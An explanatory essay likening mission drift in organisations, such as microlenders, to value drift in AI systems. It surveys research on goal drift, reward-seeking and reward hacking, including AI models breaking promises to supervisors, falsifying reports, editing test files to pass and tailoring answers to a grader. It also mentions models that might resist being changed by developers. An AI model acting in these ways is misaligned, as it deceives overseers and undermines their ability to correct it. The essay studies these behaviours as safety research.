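# Organisational mission drift as an analogy for value drift in AI systems

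## What is mission drift, and what would its counterpart in an AI system be?

Mission drift is a gap that opens over time between what an organisation does and the purpose its founders gave it, or the purpose outsiders know it for. Scholars mostly apply the term to social enterprises, which are businesses set up to solve a social problem, but universities, other firms and public agencies can drift too. The proposed counterpart in AI is value drift, a change after training or release in what a system in effect aims at or gives weight to, which its developers did not intend. Some writers look to organisations for causes to watch for and remedies to borrow, because there is a long record of organisations drifting and trying to prevent it, and hardly any record for AI systems that keep learning after release. How useful the comparison is depends on whether the two kinds of drift come about in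 the same way.

### A case from microfinance

Microfinance, the business of lending very small sums to people too poor for an ordinary bank, is the standard example of mission drift. Muhammad Yunus founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh in 1983 to make such loans, and won a Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. In *Sacrificing Microcredit for Megaprofits*, Yunus (2011) criticised much of the industry and dated the trouble to about 2005, when many nonprofit lenders began turning into commercial companies. Compartamos, a Mexican lender, sold shares to the public in 2007, and SKS Microfinance, India's largest microlender, raised $358 million the same way in 2010. Yunus argued that such banks had to raise interest rates, and to market and collect their loans aggressively, to earn a return for shareholders. Indian borrowers felt exploited and stopped repaying. Yunus called this a worrying "mission drift" in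 the lenders' motivation.

His complaint was about profit and harsh treatment, but economists who study the sector usually look for a shift toward richer clients. In *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, Armendáriz and Szafarz (2011) say that a lender drifts when it finds it profitable to serve better-off people without bank accounts and crowds out the poor in doing so. The usual measure is average loan size, since poorer people borrow less. Among the ten large lenders Armendáriz and Szafarz compare, the average loan was about $67 at ASA in Bangladesh and $450 at Compartamos.

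A lender's average loan can rise for reasons other than mission drift. A borrower who repays on time may qualify for a bigger loan next year, and a lender may take on better-off clients so that their payments cover the cost of lending to the poor. Mexico is also richer than Bangladesh, which could make its average loan larger. Armendáriz and Szafarz conclude that outside researchers cannot tell from loan sizes whether a lender has lost its purpose or found a good way of paying for it. Karlan, Zinman and Mullainathan (2011), who had worked with both of the banks Yunus named, urged readers in *Is Microcredit now giving rise to Loan Sharks?* to reserve judgement until the data came in. Serrano-Cinca et al. later judged that some lenders had abandoned their mission but that the industry as a whole probably had not.

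### Drift, strategy, fraud and failure

The most careful definition of mission drift comes from management theory. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) defines it as a perceived discontinuity between an organisation's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. On this definition, whether an organisation has drifted depends on an audience's judgement, and it can drift without having a written mission statement, because people also infer a mission from years of consistent conduct. One of the paper's examples is Facebook, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had long said that it existed to make the world more open and connected. When reporters showed that Facebook had let phone makers reach large amounts of users' personal data, critics thought it had strayed from that aim, and the company responded with a new mission statement and an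 advertising campaign.

Grimes and colleagues argue that organisations end up in this position because they must answer to the values of customers, funders, regulators and their own staff, which conflict and keep changing. Audiences then judge separately whether a departure from the mission is true to the organisation's identity and whether it is a sensible response to its surroundings. A departure can do badly on one and well on the other, so drift may help an organisation to survive. This conclusion contradicts earlier scholars who treated drift as plain mismanagement.

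Their definition is wide enough to take in change that leaders plan and announce. Google's moves into robotics and biotechnology count, although audiences forgave them more readily because they looked deliberate. For a comparison with AI the narrower case is the useful one, in which conduct moves away from the purpose and nobody decided that it should. That leaves out three neighbouring things:

- **Open strategic change.** The people in charge choose a new purpose and say so, which gives others a chance to object.
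- **Fraud.** Somebody intends the departure and hides it.
- **Failure.** The organisation still pursues its purpose and falls short, as a relief charity does when its lorries break down.

Real cases mix these. Compartamos sold shares to the public as a strategy, but Yunus objected to what came afterwards, which resulted from the demands that shareholders make on any bank and did not require anyone's vote. A claim of drift also always needs a reference point, and the choice of reference point can decide whether the claim holds. In the table of missions that Armendáriz and Szafarz compiled, Compartamos described its main aim as creating "development opportunities" and did not mention poverty reduction. It is therefore much harder to show that the bank drifted from its own stated aim than from what the public took microcredit to be for.

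### How a model gets its behaviour

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most AI agents, is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training consists of adjusting the weights when the model's output is wrong. The weights largely determine how the model behaves, and the model contains no list of rules that its makers could consult to see what it is for.

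Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next word better. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, give the quantity that training drives down:

L = −(1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next, and the sum runs over all T words of the text. L gets smaller as the predictions improve. The result is a model that can continue almost any text but has little tendency to follow instructions.

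Post-training supplies that tendency. Developers show the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, a form of training in which behaviour that earns a higher score becomes more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model behaves as they want.

Developers increasingly write down what they want from a model in a document generally known as a specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. A specification affects the model only as far as developers turn it into training material, scores and instructions, and parts of it can be lost at each of those steps.

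### Two ways to change after release

One way an AI system's values could drift is through new training, which alters its weights. At present this happens in separate rounds. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that a leading model's weights stay fixed once it is in use, so praising a chatbot for a good answer doesn't change them. Developers later train the model further and release an updated version. Each round carries a known risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a new task gets sharply worse at an old one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the update overwriting parts of the network that the earlier behaviour still depended on. The same could happen to behaviour that developers had trained in for safety.

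Many researchers want models to keep learning while they are in use, which is called continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates how this differs from current practice with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Today its developers train it, freeze its weights, test it and release it, so users get the same model that passed the tests. With continual learning, CodeBot's training continues as people use it, so the test results may no longer describe the model they are using.

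A model's behaviour can also change without any change to its weights, because it depends on the model's context, the text it is currently working from. Many agents also keep a memory, notes that they store and read again later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes to make this the main channel of learning, with lessons building up in memory while the model stays intact. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats weights as a slow store and context as a fast one. Models that trained both together stayed up to 70 per cent closer to their starting point than models that learned through the weights alone, by a standard measure of how far output probabilities have moved.

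Memory is also easier to repair. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, notes that an operator can correct or delete a stored item without retraining the model. But memory can go wrong even when the weights don't change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent repeatedly summarises its notes on a user. Even if no single summary is badly wrong, a mild preference gets a little stronger each time, until the agent acts on it against the user's actual wishes.

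### Recognising value drift

The distinctions drawn for organisations also apply to AI systems. If developers retrain a model to behave differently and announce it, the change is open. If an intruder tampers with the weights, the change is deliberate. A model that tries to do a task and fails lacks ability. If training never instilled the intended values, the model cannot have drifted from them, however badly it behaves.

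Nobody can read a model's aims off its weights as one reads an organisation's charter, so the evidence has to come from what the model does or from inspecting its internal activity, for which methods are still partial. Asking the model doesn't avoid this problem, because its answer is also output. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed their experiments around this difficulty. They studied goal drift, which is narrower than value drift and means an agent's tendency to depart over time from the objective in its instructions. Each model managed a portfolio in a simulated stock market, with orders either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Messages from stakeholders and news about rival funds then pressed it towards the other goal without ever ordering a change. The researchers judged the models by their trades.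 On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1, models with a plainly worded order to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic order cut the scores sharply. When the researchers asked some of the models what goal they were following, the answers matched the trades fairly well, which is mildly reassuring, though the models had no evident reason to mislead in this setting.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, put later models through the same simulation with a simpler score:

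drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) / B

A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. A portfolio entirely on target scores 0, an even split scores 0.5, and one entirely off target scores 1. Under pressure alone, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, stayed near zero for 30 steps. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and several that had stayed near zero continued the drift. Their weights were the same in both conditions and only the record they were given differed, so context alone can carry drift from one system to another. GPT-5.1 was the only model that resisted consistently across the experiments.

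Even this evidence can be interpreted in different ways. In one version, some models spent new money correctly but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count that as drift, though clumsiness might produce the same portfolio. In another, GPT-5-mini strayed under a loosely worded instruction but stopped when the wording became explicit, which suggests that it had misunderstood. Loan size presents the same problem, though the data here are much better. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still have no agreed way to tell acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives, from acting on a misreading of the order.

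Both stock-market studies tested only goals supplied in a prompt. They are good evidence about the context route, but they don't show whether values trained into the weights would shift in a similar way.

### Where the comparison comes from

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contains the best-known statement of the worry, though it describes its discussion of goal drift as the most speculative part of the work. People gain and lose desires throughout their lives, and the values of whole societies can change for the worse, as in Nazi Germany and the American Red Scare of 1947 to 1957. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the goals of AI agents might change in equally unforeseen ways, either individually or in groups whose members imitate and compete with one another. This requires agents that keep adapting after training, which they expect because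 adaptable agents will be more useful.

Their overview discusses organisations elsewhere, as places where accidents happen. *Corporate Value Drift*, a brief blog post by eordano from January 2026, makes the small step from societies to firms. The post describes how a corporation needs money to pursue its mission and, while earning that money, comes to put the mission second. It gives no evidence that AI systems do the same.

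Hendrycks and colleagues propose a mechanism they call intrinsification. People want some things for their own sake and others as a means. Money starts as a means, but because having it regularly coincides with the pleasure of getting what one wants, the brain comes to associate the two, and in time money produces the pleasure by itself. People then pursue it with nothing in particular to buy. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever led to a reward, so if some condition, such as having more resources or power, regularly accompanies success, a model might learn to seek that condition even where it no longer serves the original goal. Researchers who study organisations have long described a similar process called goal displacement, in which a means, such as a rule, a measure or survival, becomes an end in itself.

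Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of this. They told agents to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to return to the real goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the goal almost perfectly after 64. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction alone did not explain it. When they replaced the agents' own earlier replies with random sentences, the agents became more likely to drift the more of these sentences they had seen. The results are only suggestive, since most of the correlations fell short of statistical significance, but they favour the explanation that the models were repeating the pattern in front of them. No reward had taught them to value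 profit. GPT-4o mini therefore seems closer to an office that follows the precedents in its files than to one that has come to treat a means as an end.

Similar outcomes are therefore a poor guide to whether the analogy holds. A parallel counts only if the same cause would produce the same effect in both the organisation and the AI system, because remedies act on causes. A change of ownership may bring back a lender that strayed because its shareholders wanted higher returns, but it would make no difference to an agent that strayed because its context was full of bad precedent. The remedy for the agent is to clear its context.

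### Which parts correspond

The table applies that test, provisionally, to the parts of an organisation that people most often compare with parts of an AI system.

| In an organisation | In an AI system | Fit | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Developers | Close | Both choose the purpose at the outset, and both have to convey it to something they do not fully control. Developers can also retrain the system later. |
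| Charter | Specification | Loose | People read a charter and can hold their managers to it. A specification works largely through the training that developers build from it. |
| Staff | Weights, or successive versions of a model | Loose | Staff bring aims of their own from outside and can resign. Weights hold what training has left in them. |
| Pay | Reward in reinforcement learning | Fairly close | Both make the behaviour that earns them more common. An employee wants the pay, whereas a reward is a number that steers changes to the weights. |
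| Custom | Context and memory | Close | A record of past conduct guides the next step, whether or not the past conduct was right. |
| Board | Overseer: the people or programs that monitor a system and can stop it | Loose | A board depends heavily on what managers tell it. An overseer can read every output, though perhaps not understand it. |
| Audit | Evaluation | Close | Outsiders check a sample of conduct, and conduct under test may differ from the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly only in the laboratory. |

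The row for staff is the least settled because the AI counterpart could be either a model's weights or its successive versions, and the two lead to different expectations. If the weights are like a single long-serving employee, drift would resemble a person changing their mind, and a model with fixed weights could drift only through its context and memory. If successive versions are like generations of recruits, the danger arises when each version learns from material that the last one helped to produce. The takeover experiment of Menon and colleagues fits neither comparison very well. In it, a capable model took over a half-finished task from a weaker one, read the record of the earlier work, and in several cases continued the weaker model's mistake.

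## How do rewards and measures pull an organisation off its purpose, and does training do the same to a model?

Reward in reinforcement learning resembles pay, which is the main reason to suspect that AI systems could drift from the same causes as organisations. Social scientists had described several ways rewards go wrong long before anyone trained a language model. The oldest of these accounts starts with rules, and pay is secondary.

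### Rules and measures that replace the purpose

The American sociologist Robert Merton described goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A large office has to behave predictably, so it requires its staff to follow the rules. It offers them steady promotion and a pension, which they risk losing if they break the rules, and it encourages pride in correct procedure. Merton thought that offices tend to instil more of this pride than the work strictly needs, as a safety margin. The staff then become attached to the rules instead of the aim behind them. Eventually a clerk applies a rule to a case nobody foresaw, and the office defeats its own purpose.

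Merton illustrated this with the case of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. The US Department of Labor held that Balchen could not become a citizen because he had not lived in the country for five continuous years. He had been away in the Antarctic with Byrd's American expedition, on a ship that flew the American flag.

The essay has no data on how often this happens. Merton claims that the clerk at first follows the rule because it serves the office's purpose, but comes to care about the rule for its own sake. This change in motive is the interesting part for a comparison with AI.

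Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) gives an explanation that doesn't require any such change. The people in his examples can see what the organisation hopes for, but they do what it rewards. One insurance company hoped its staff would pay claims accurately, but it tracked returned cheques, letters of complaint and the number of claims staff settled within two days. New staff soon learned the unwritten rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because underpaid policyholders wrote angry letters, overpaid ones usually kept quiet, and checking the details with a doctor took time.

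Kerr's example of orphanages is closer to mission drift. Society hopes they will place children in good homes. But the budget, the number of staff and the director's standing all grow with the number of children in residence, which gives the director reasons to make adoption difficult. Kerr blamed much of the problem on managers' preference for things they can count and behaviour they can see.

The two accounts differ on what happens when the organisation changes the reward. Kerr's claims staff should start ringing doctors if the insurance company starts counting overpayments, whereas Merton's clerk would go on applying the old rule.

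### Eight hours and two tasks

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave this kind of problem its standard economic form in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). Incentive pay can make people work harder, but it also affects which parts of the job they focus on. If an employer pays a bonus for the part it can measure, people put less effort into the parts it can't. In one of their examples, teaching, a school can count test results but can hardly measure whether pupils have become more curious.

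A small example shows how much this can cost. A teacher has eight hours, and spends x of them on test preparation and y on everything else. The day's work is worth

value = 2√x + 2√y, where x + y = 8

Because of the square roots, each further hour on either task adds less than the one before. An even split of the eight hours is best, and gives a value of 2√4 + 2√4 = 8. If the teacher spends all eight hours on the test, the value is 2√8, or about 5.66.

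Most bonuses don't push people to that extreme. Suppose the teacher cares equally about both kinds of result, and the bonus makes test results matter more to her. She moves hours to test preparation only until another hour on either task would be equally worthwhile to her.

| Weight of test results to the teacher, relative to the rest | Hours on the test | Value of test results | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
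| Equal (no bonus) | 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Double | 6.4 | 5.06 | 7.59 |
| Triple | 7.2 | 5.37 | 7.16 |
| Only test results count | 8 | 5.66 | 5.66 |

Between the first row and the last, the test results rise by 41 per cent while the total falls by 29 per cent, so a head who sees only the test results will think the bonus is working. But a small bonus does only modest damage, which may be why so many organisations live with this problem for years.

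Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important part of a job can't be measured, it may be best to pay no bonus for the rest. A flat salary can then be a sensible choice, even though it looks like a failure to motivate people. Employers can also divide the work, so that one person does the measurable tasks with strong incentives and another does the rest for a flat salary. Both remedies assume that people will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus, since a teacher who worked only for bonuses would do nothing on a flat salary.

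### Owners who would each have voted no

Owners, like staff, can pull a firm off its purpose, even when they care about it. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this "amoral drift" in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). Their argument depends on the difference between shareholders voting and selling their shares.

A firm has 100 shareholders with one share each. If it operates cleanly, a share is worth $100. If it pollutes, a share is worth $110, and the pollution costs people outside the firm $3,000 in all. Each shareholder counts a dollar of other people's losses as one cent of her own.

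First the shareholders vote on whether to pollute. A vote has an effect only if it decides the result, so each shareholder should vote as if hers will. Polluting would earn her $10 and the other shareholders $990, but it would cost outsiders $3,000, so other people would lose a net $2,010. She weighs their losses at 1% of her own, which makes this loss count as $20.10. That is more than $10, so she votes against polluting, and so does every other shareholder.

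Then a bidder who intends to pollute offers $105 for every share. Once he has a majority, he can force out anyone who refused, at $100. Each shareholder gains $5 by selling now, whether or not her share gives him control. But her decision causes the harm, which she weighs at about $20, only if her share does give him control. She therefore sells unless she thinks the chance of that is above about one in four. The others reason the same way, and the firm starts polluting even though all of them would have voted to keep it clean.

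This result is theoretical and depends on people caring only about harm they cause themselves. A shareholder who refused on principle to deal with a polluter would keep her share. But the result explains how a company can abandon a purpose that every owner supports, and legal scholars have since applied the idea to AI companies.

Training has no obvious equivalent, since a model has no owners inside it. The nearest thing is perhaps many users each clicking "thumbs up" on an answer that flatters them. If a developer trains on those clicks, the next version will flatter more. Few of the users might have voted for that, but no single click determines the result. The drift would then start with the people who supply the reward.

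### What the microfinance figures can show

Microfinance should be a good place to look for these mechanisms. A $100 loan takes about as much paperwork as a $1,000 loan, so managers who want lower costs, loan officers on commission and shareholders who want a return all have reasons to prefer larger loans and the better-off borrowers who can take them.

In *Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch examined 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, bigger institutions did worse on measures of reaching the poor, such as average loan size. The pattern was weaker among those that lent to groups whose members answer for one another's debts. A pull towards richer clients would produce this pattern. But the study mainly compared different lenders and did not follow each one over time, so a big lender to individuals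 may have served shopkeepers from the start.

Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm's *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010) covers 379 lenders in 74 countries over 11 years. Across the industry, the average loan did not grow, and lenders did not shift towards individual loans or city customers. Loans tended to be larger where the profit per client was higher, and also where the cost per client was higher. Mersland and Strøm concluded that lenders should keep their costs down. The results suggest that the pull towards larger loans is real but that on average something offset it, probably efficiency. The profit result is hard to interpret, though, because larger loans bring in more profit per client whatever the reason for making them.

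Armendáriz and Szafarz compared the loan sizes of ten large lenders, but their main contribution was a theoretical model. In the model, whether a lender drifts depends on its mission, how much more it costs to serve the poor, and the mix of possible clients in its region. Two lenders with the same mission could therefore make very different loans.

Average loan size is a weak measure because it can rise by the same amount whether a lender reaches more poor people or fewer. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each. It takes on 200 better-off clients who borrow $1,000 each, and uses the profit to serve another 500 poor people. It now reaches 50 per cent more poor people, and its average loan has risen from $100 to $206. A second lender starts from the same position, drops half of its poor clients and takes on 67 better-off ones. Its average loan also rises to $206.

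Counting poor clients directly would distinguish the two cases, but few lenders have the household surveys this requires. If donors began to reward a low average loan, lenders could split each loan in two, which would be another example of the folly Kerr described.

### How a reward spreads a trait

In reinforcement learning, a model typically makes many attempts at a task, and a grader, usually automated, scores them. The training procedure doesn't need to identify what earned a high score. Anything that was more common in the high-scoring attempts tends to become more frequent, even if it didn't contribute to the scores.

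*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats this as an evolutionary process and applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track a trait in a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is its success, and a bar marks an average. The first term, selection, is positive when attempts with the trait score better than those without it. The second, transmission, covers any change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

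Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at some coding tasks. In 20 of them it reasons at length about what the grader will check, and 16 of those pass. Of the other 80, half pass. If the next round consisted of copies of the 56 passing attempts, the share with reasoning about the grader would rise from 20 to 29 per cent. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share would be just over half after three rounds. Real training shifts probabilities instead of copying attempts, so the numbers would differ, but selection would still favour reasoning about the grader.

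*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained the model on school mathematics problems and rewarded only correct answers. They tracked features of its activity that initially correlated with high reward, low reward or neither, without needing to know what the features meant. They trained only the later layers, which removed the transmission term and left only selection. Over 20 updates, the equation accurately described how the features changed. The features levelled off early, while the model kept improving at the problems.

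Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training set-ups. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments about what training will produce, so that developers can find and act on the pressure behind an unwanted trait. The framework predicts, among other things, that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward.

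More varied training may favour a model that works out what the grader rewards, because that can help on nearly every test, while a trick for passing one type of test doesn't help on the others. But ordinary competence also helps on nearly every test, so variety alone doesn't determine which general strategy the model learns. This prediction matters because more varied training is also a standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson.

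### Testing whether a model works for its grade

An orphanage director who places children quickly might do so out of love for them or because the board counts placements. An observer can't tell which until the board changes what it counts. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in models. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model gives the same answers as one that follows the developers' wishes.

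So the researchers made the two disagree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the fuller account of the method. The researchers generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company style guides, that presented some preference of the grader as an established fact, and then trained copies of the model on them. None of the documents described an AI system acting on the preference, so the model could not just imitate one. Stating the preference in the prompt would not work well, because a capable model may disbelieve it or suspect a test.

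The first tests used harmless points of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes single quotes and users like double. Another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between them:

grader gap = R(grader wants single, users want double) − R(grader wants double, users want single)

R is the share of programs that use single quotes. A model that always follows the grader's preference scores 1, one that always follows users' preferences scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. The grader and users must want different things because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, and follow it for their sake. Economists can't run this test on a bank, because they can't create two copies of Compartamos and give them opposite beliefs about what shareholders want.

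Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a made-up European law. When two of those three conflicted and the grader was not involved, the difference in their influence changed comparatively little. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on short Python problems but inconsistent on a set of longer programming exercises.

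Another test concerned keeping a promise, which matters more than the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could then finish the job only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another had learned the opposite. Between the early and late checkpoints, the rate at which the first copy broke its promise rose from 40 to 87 per cent, while the second copy's rate fell from 24 to 9 per cent. A further test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

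The late checkpoint broke its promises at about the same 87 per cent rate before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. They did change the other figure, and the belief that the grader rewards honesty was enough to make a mostly dishonest model mostly honest.

Some of the model's reasoning also supports this. In one run that Højmark and colleagues show, a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model inferred this and answered 4. This example is hand-picked, though, and models can act on such beliefs without writing them down.

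The method also picked out two openly available models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. Redwood had rewarded them for passing coding tests by any means, and both had learned to edit the test files. This is reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score without doing the intended task. Alongside this, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fictional documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models seem to have acquired a broader tendency along with the cheating.

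The growth over training may not generalise, because it comes from one run of one model, mostly on short tasks. The researchers considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason at greater length, and concluded that neither explained the result. They had to rework their documents many times before the method produced reliable results, and they warn that it could miss reward-seeking in a new model.

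In December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the work on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking or the documents didn't have their intended effect on the model, and nobody yet knows which. The result is at least a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

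Højmark and colleagues review related evidence from Anthropic's reports on its own models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. Claude Fable 5's internal activity tracked which environments were easier to exploit, and did so more as training went on. When researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This last result suggests that awareness of the grader was helping the model earn reward, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to satisfy it.

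### Pay uses motives, reward forms them

Kerr's claims staff had their motives before the insurance company hired them. They wanted to keep their jobs, and the company's measures only determined what they had to do to keep them. A model doesn't bring a wish for reward to its training in the same way, and it can learn to act in ways that earn reward without having any notion of reward. When training ends, the reward stops but the model keeps the dispositions it learned, whereas an employee whose bonus disappears may well go back to working as before.

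Selection can even produce behaviour that no wage-earner would choose. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model from economics to a "lineage", meaning the copies of one agent or its successive versions. In every generation all the copies face the same situation, and people discard those whose action they do not reward. Suppose that people reward sending a document in 70 per cent of generations and withholding it in the rest, with no warning of which it will be. An employee who wanted the most pay would send it every time. A lineage that did so would die out the first time people wanted the document withheld. If a fraction f of the copies send it, the lineage's long-run growth depends on

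0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f)

and this is greatest when f is 0.7. The surviving population therefore sends the document 70 per cent of the time, though no copy wants to survive. Actual developers are less drastic. They average rewards over many attempts, and that would push a model towards always sending the document, as pay does. The difference should matter more when they choose between whole versions of a model and keep or drop each one.

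Reward and pay are therefore different causes, but reward can produce a model that responds to reward as an employee responds to pay. The late o3 checkpoint seems to be an example. Its conduct changed when it acquired a new belief about what the grader would reward, even though it received no new reward for honesty. The claims staff's conduct would change in much the same way after a memo about overpayments. The early checkpoint responded far less, so the model seems to have become more like Kerr's staff during training. The process was closer to the one Merton described, in which motives change. However, Merton's clerk changed through pride and fear of losing a pension, and nothing suggests that a model needs either.

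This process could also favour motives similar to reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several of these are at least about as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model that wanted developers to leave it unchanged could earn the same scores as one that wanted the scores themselves, but it would have no reason to go on pleasing graders once they could no longer change it.

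Holmström and Milgrom's result applies only partly to models. The teacher has eight hours, so time spent on the test has to come from something else. Training has no such fixed limit, so the same run can make a model better at both passing tests and writing readable code. A loss is unavoidable only when two goals conflict, as when a model must either break a promise or leave the job undone. As a rough equivalent of the flat salary, developers can use less reinforcement learning or add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as the researchers did to a small extent in the mathematics experiment. They then rely on whatever earlier training instilled, as a school with flat salaries relies on its teachers' interest in teaching, and the model ends up somewhat less capable.

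Remedies differ more sharply. A company that corrects its bonus scheme can expect the same staff to behave differently within weeks, whereas a developer who corrects a grader has to retrain any model that has already finished training. Changing what a reward-seeking model believes about its grader seems to be a quicker remedy, but the resulting honesty may last only while the model expects to be graded. A belief that the grader values honesty cut promise-breaking from 87 to 9 per cent. Further training against dishonesty could have the same flaw if it only teaches the model more about what graders check. Højmark and colleagues therefore want developers to test for reward-seeking throughout training, and suggest that a sudden rise could be an early sign that the grader is rewarding something nobody intended.

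## What happens to a purpose when the people who hold it are replaced?

People leave organisations, and eventually nobody remains who heard the founders explain what the organisation was for. Research on turnover gives less support than one might expect to the fear that the purpose fades a little with every departure. Much depends on whether newcomers follow the founding purpose or the people who are there when they arrive.

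### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that an organisation's character comes from the kind of people in it. As Jackson and Chung (2008) explain in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, he described a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members seem like them, the organisation picks applicants who resemble its staff, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over the years the staff become more alike. Schneider thought founders played a large part in this, and that the similarity would eventually harm the organisation by making it slow to change.

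On this account, turnover protects a purpose because the people who leave are mostly those who never shared it. The purpose drifts only if something changes the kind of person who applies. If a microlender starts offering bankers' salaries, for example, bankers apply and then hire other bankers, while the field staff who joined to help the poor feel out of place and resign. The cycle then protects the new purpose as effectively as it protected the old one.

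There is better evidence that people in the same organisation have similar personalities than there is for the steps thought to make them similar. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that those in the same organisation had somewhat similar personalities. With so many managers, even a slight resemblance would be statistically significant, and a comparison at one moment can't show how the resemblance arose. In *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, Denton (1999) found that personalities varied less among employees who had served longer. This could mean that people who didn't fit had left, or that those who stayed had changed.

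Tests of single steps have found weaker support. In *Do People Make the Place?*, researchers offered people jobs at two organisations and looked at who accepted which. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs measured. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no relationship between departures and how alike people were in temperament. All these studies measured personality, which is not the same as purpose. A charity's staff could all be conscientious and sociable and still disagree about whom the charity should help.

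### A simulation in which turnover hardly matters

In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll built a computer simulation of enculturation, the process by which newcomers take on the values of the organisation they join. The simulation gives each member a score for how far they have absorbed the culture and tracks the average.

Takahashi (髙橋, 2021), in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*, a Japanese study of what helps or hinders the spread of a culture, describes the three parts of Harrison and Carroll's simulation. The first is hiring. The growth rate and the number of departures determine how many people join, and a more selective organisation gets recruits with higher and more uniform scores. The second is socialisation, in which management and colleagues raise scores while a steady decay lowers them. The third is departure. Some people leave because they have absorbed little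 of the culture, others for unrelated reasons. Harrison and Carroll found that selective hiring and stronger socialisation by management raised the average score, while the turnover rate made hardly any difference. In their later book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, they describe an organisation's culture as "quite surprisingly, very static".

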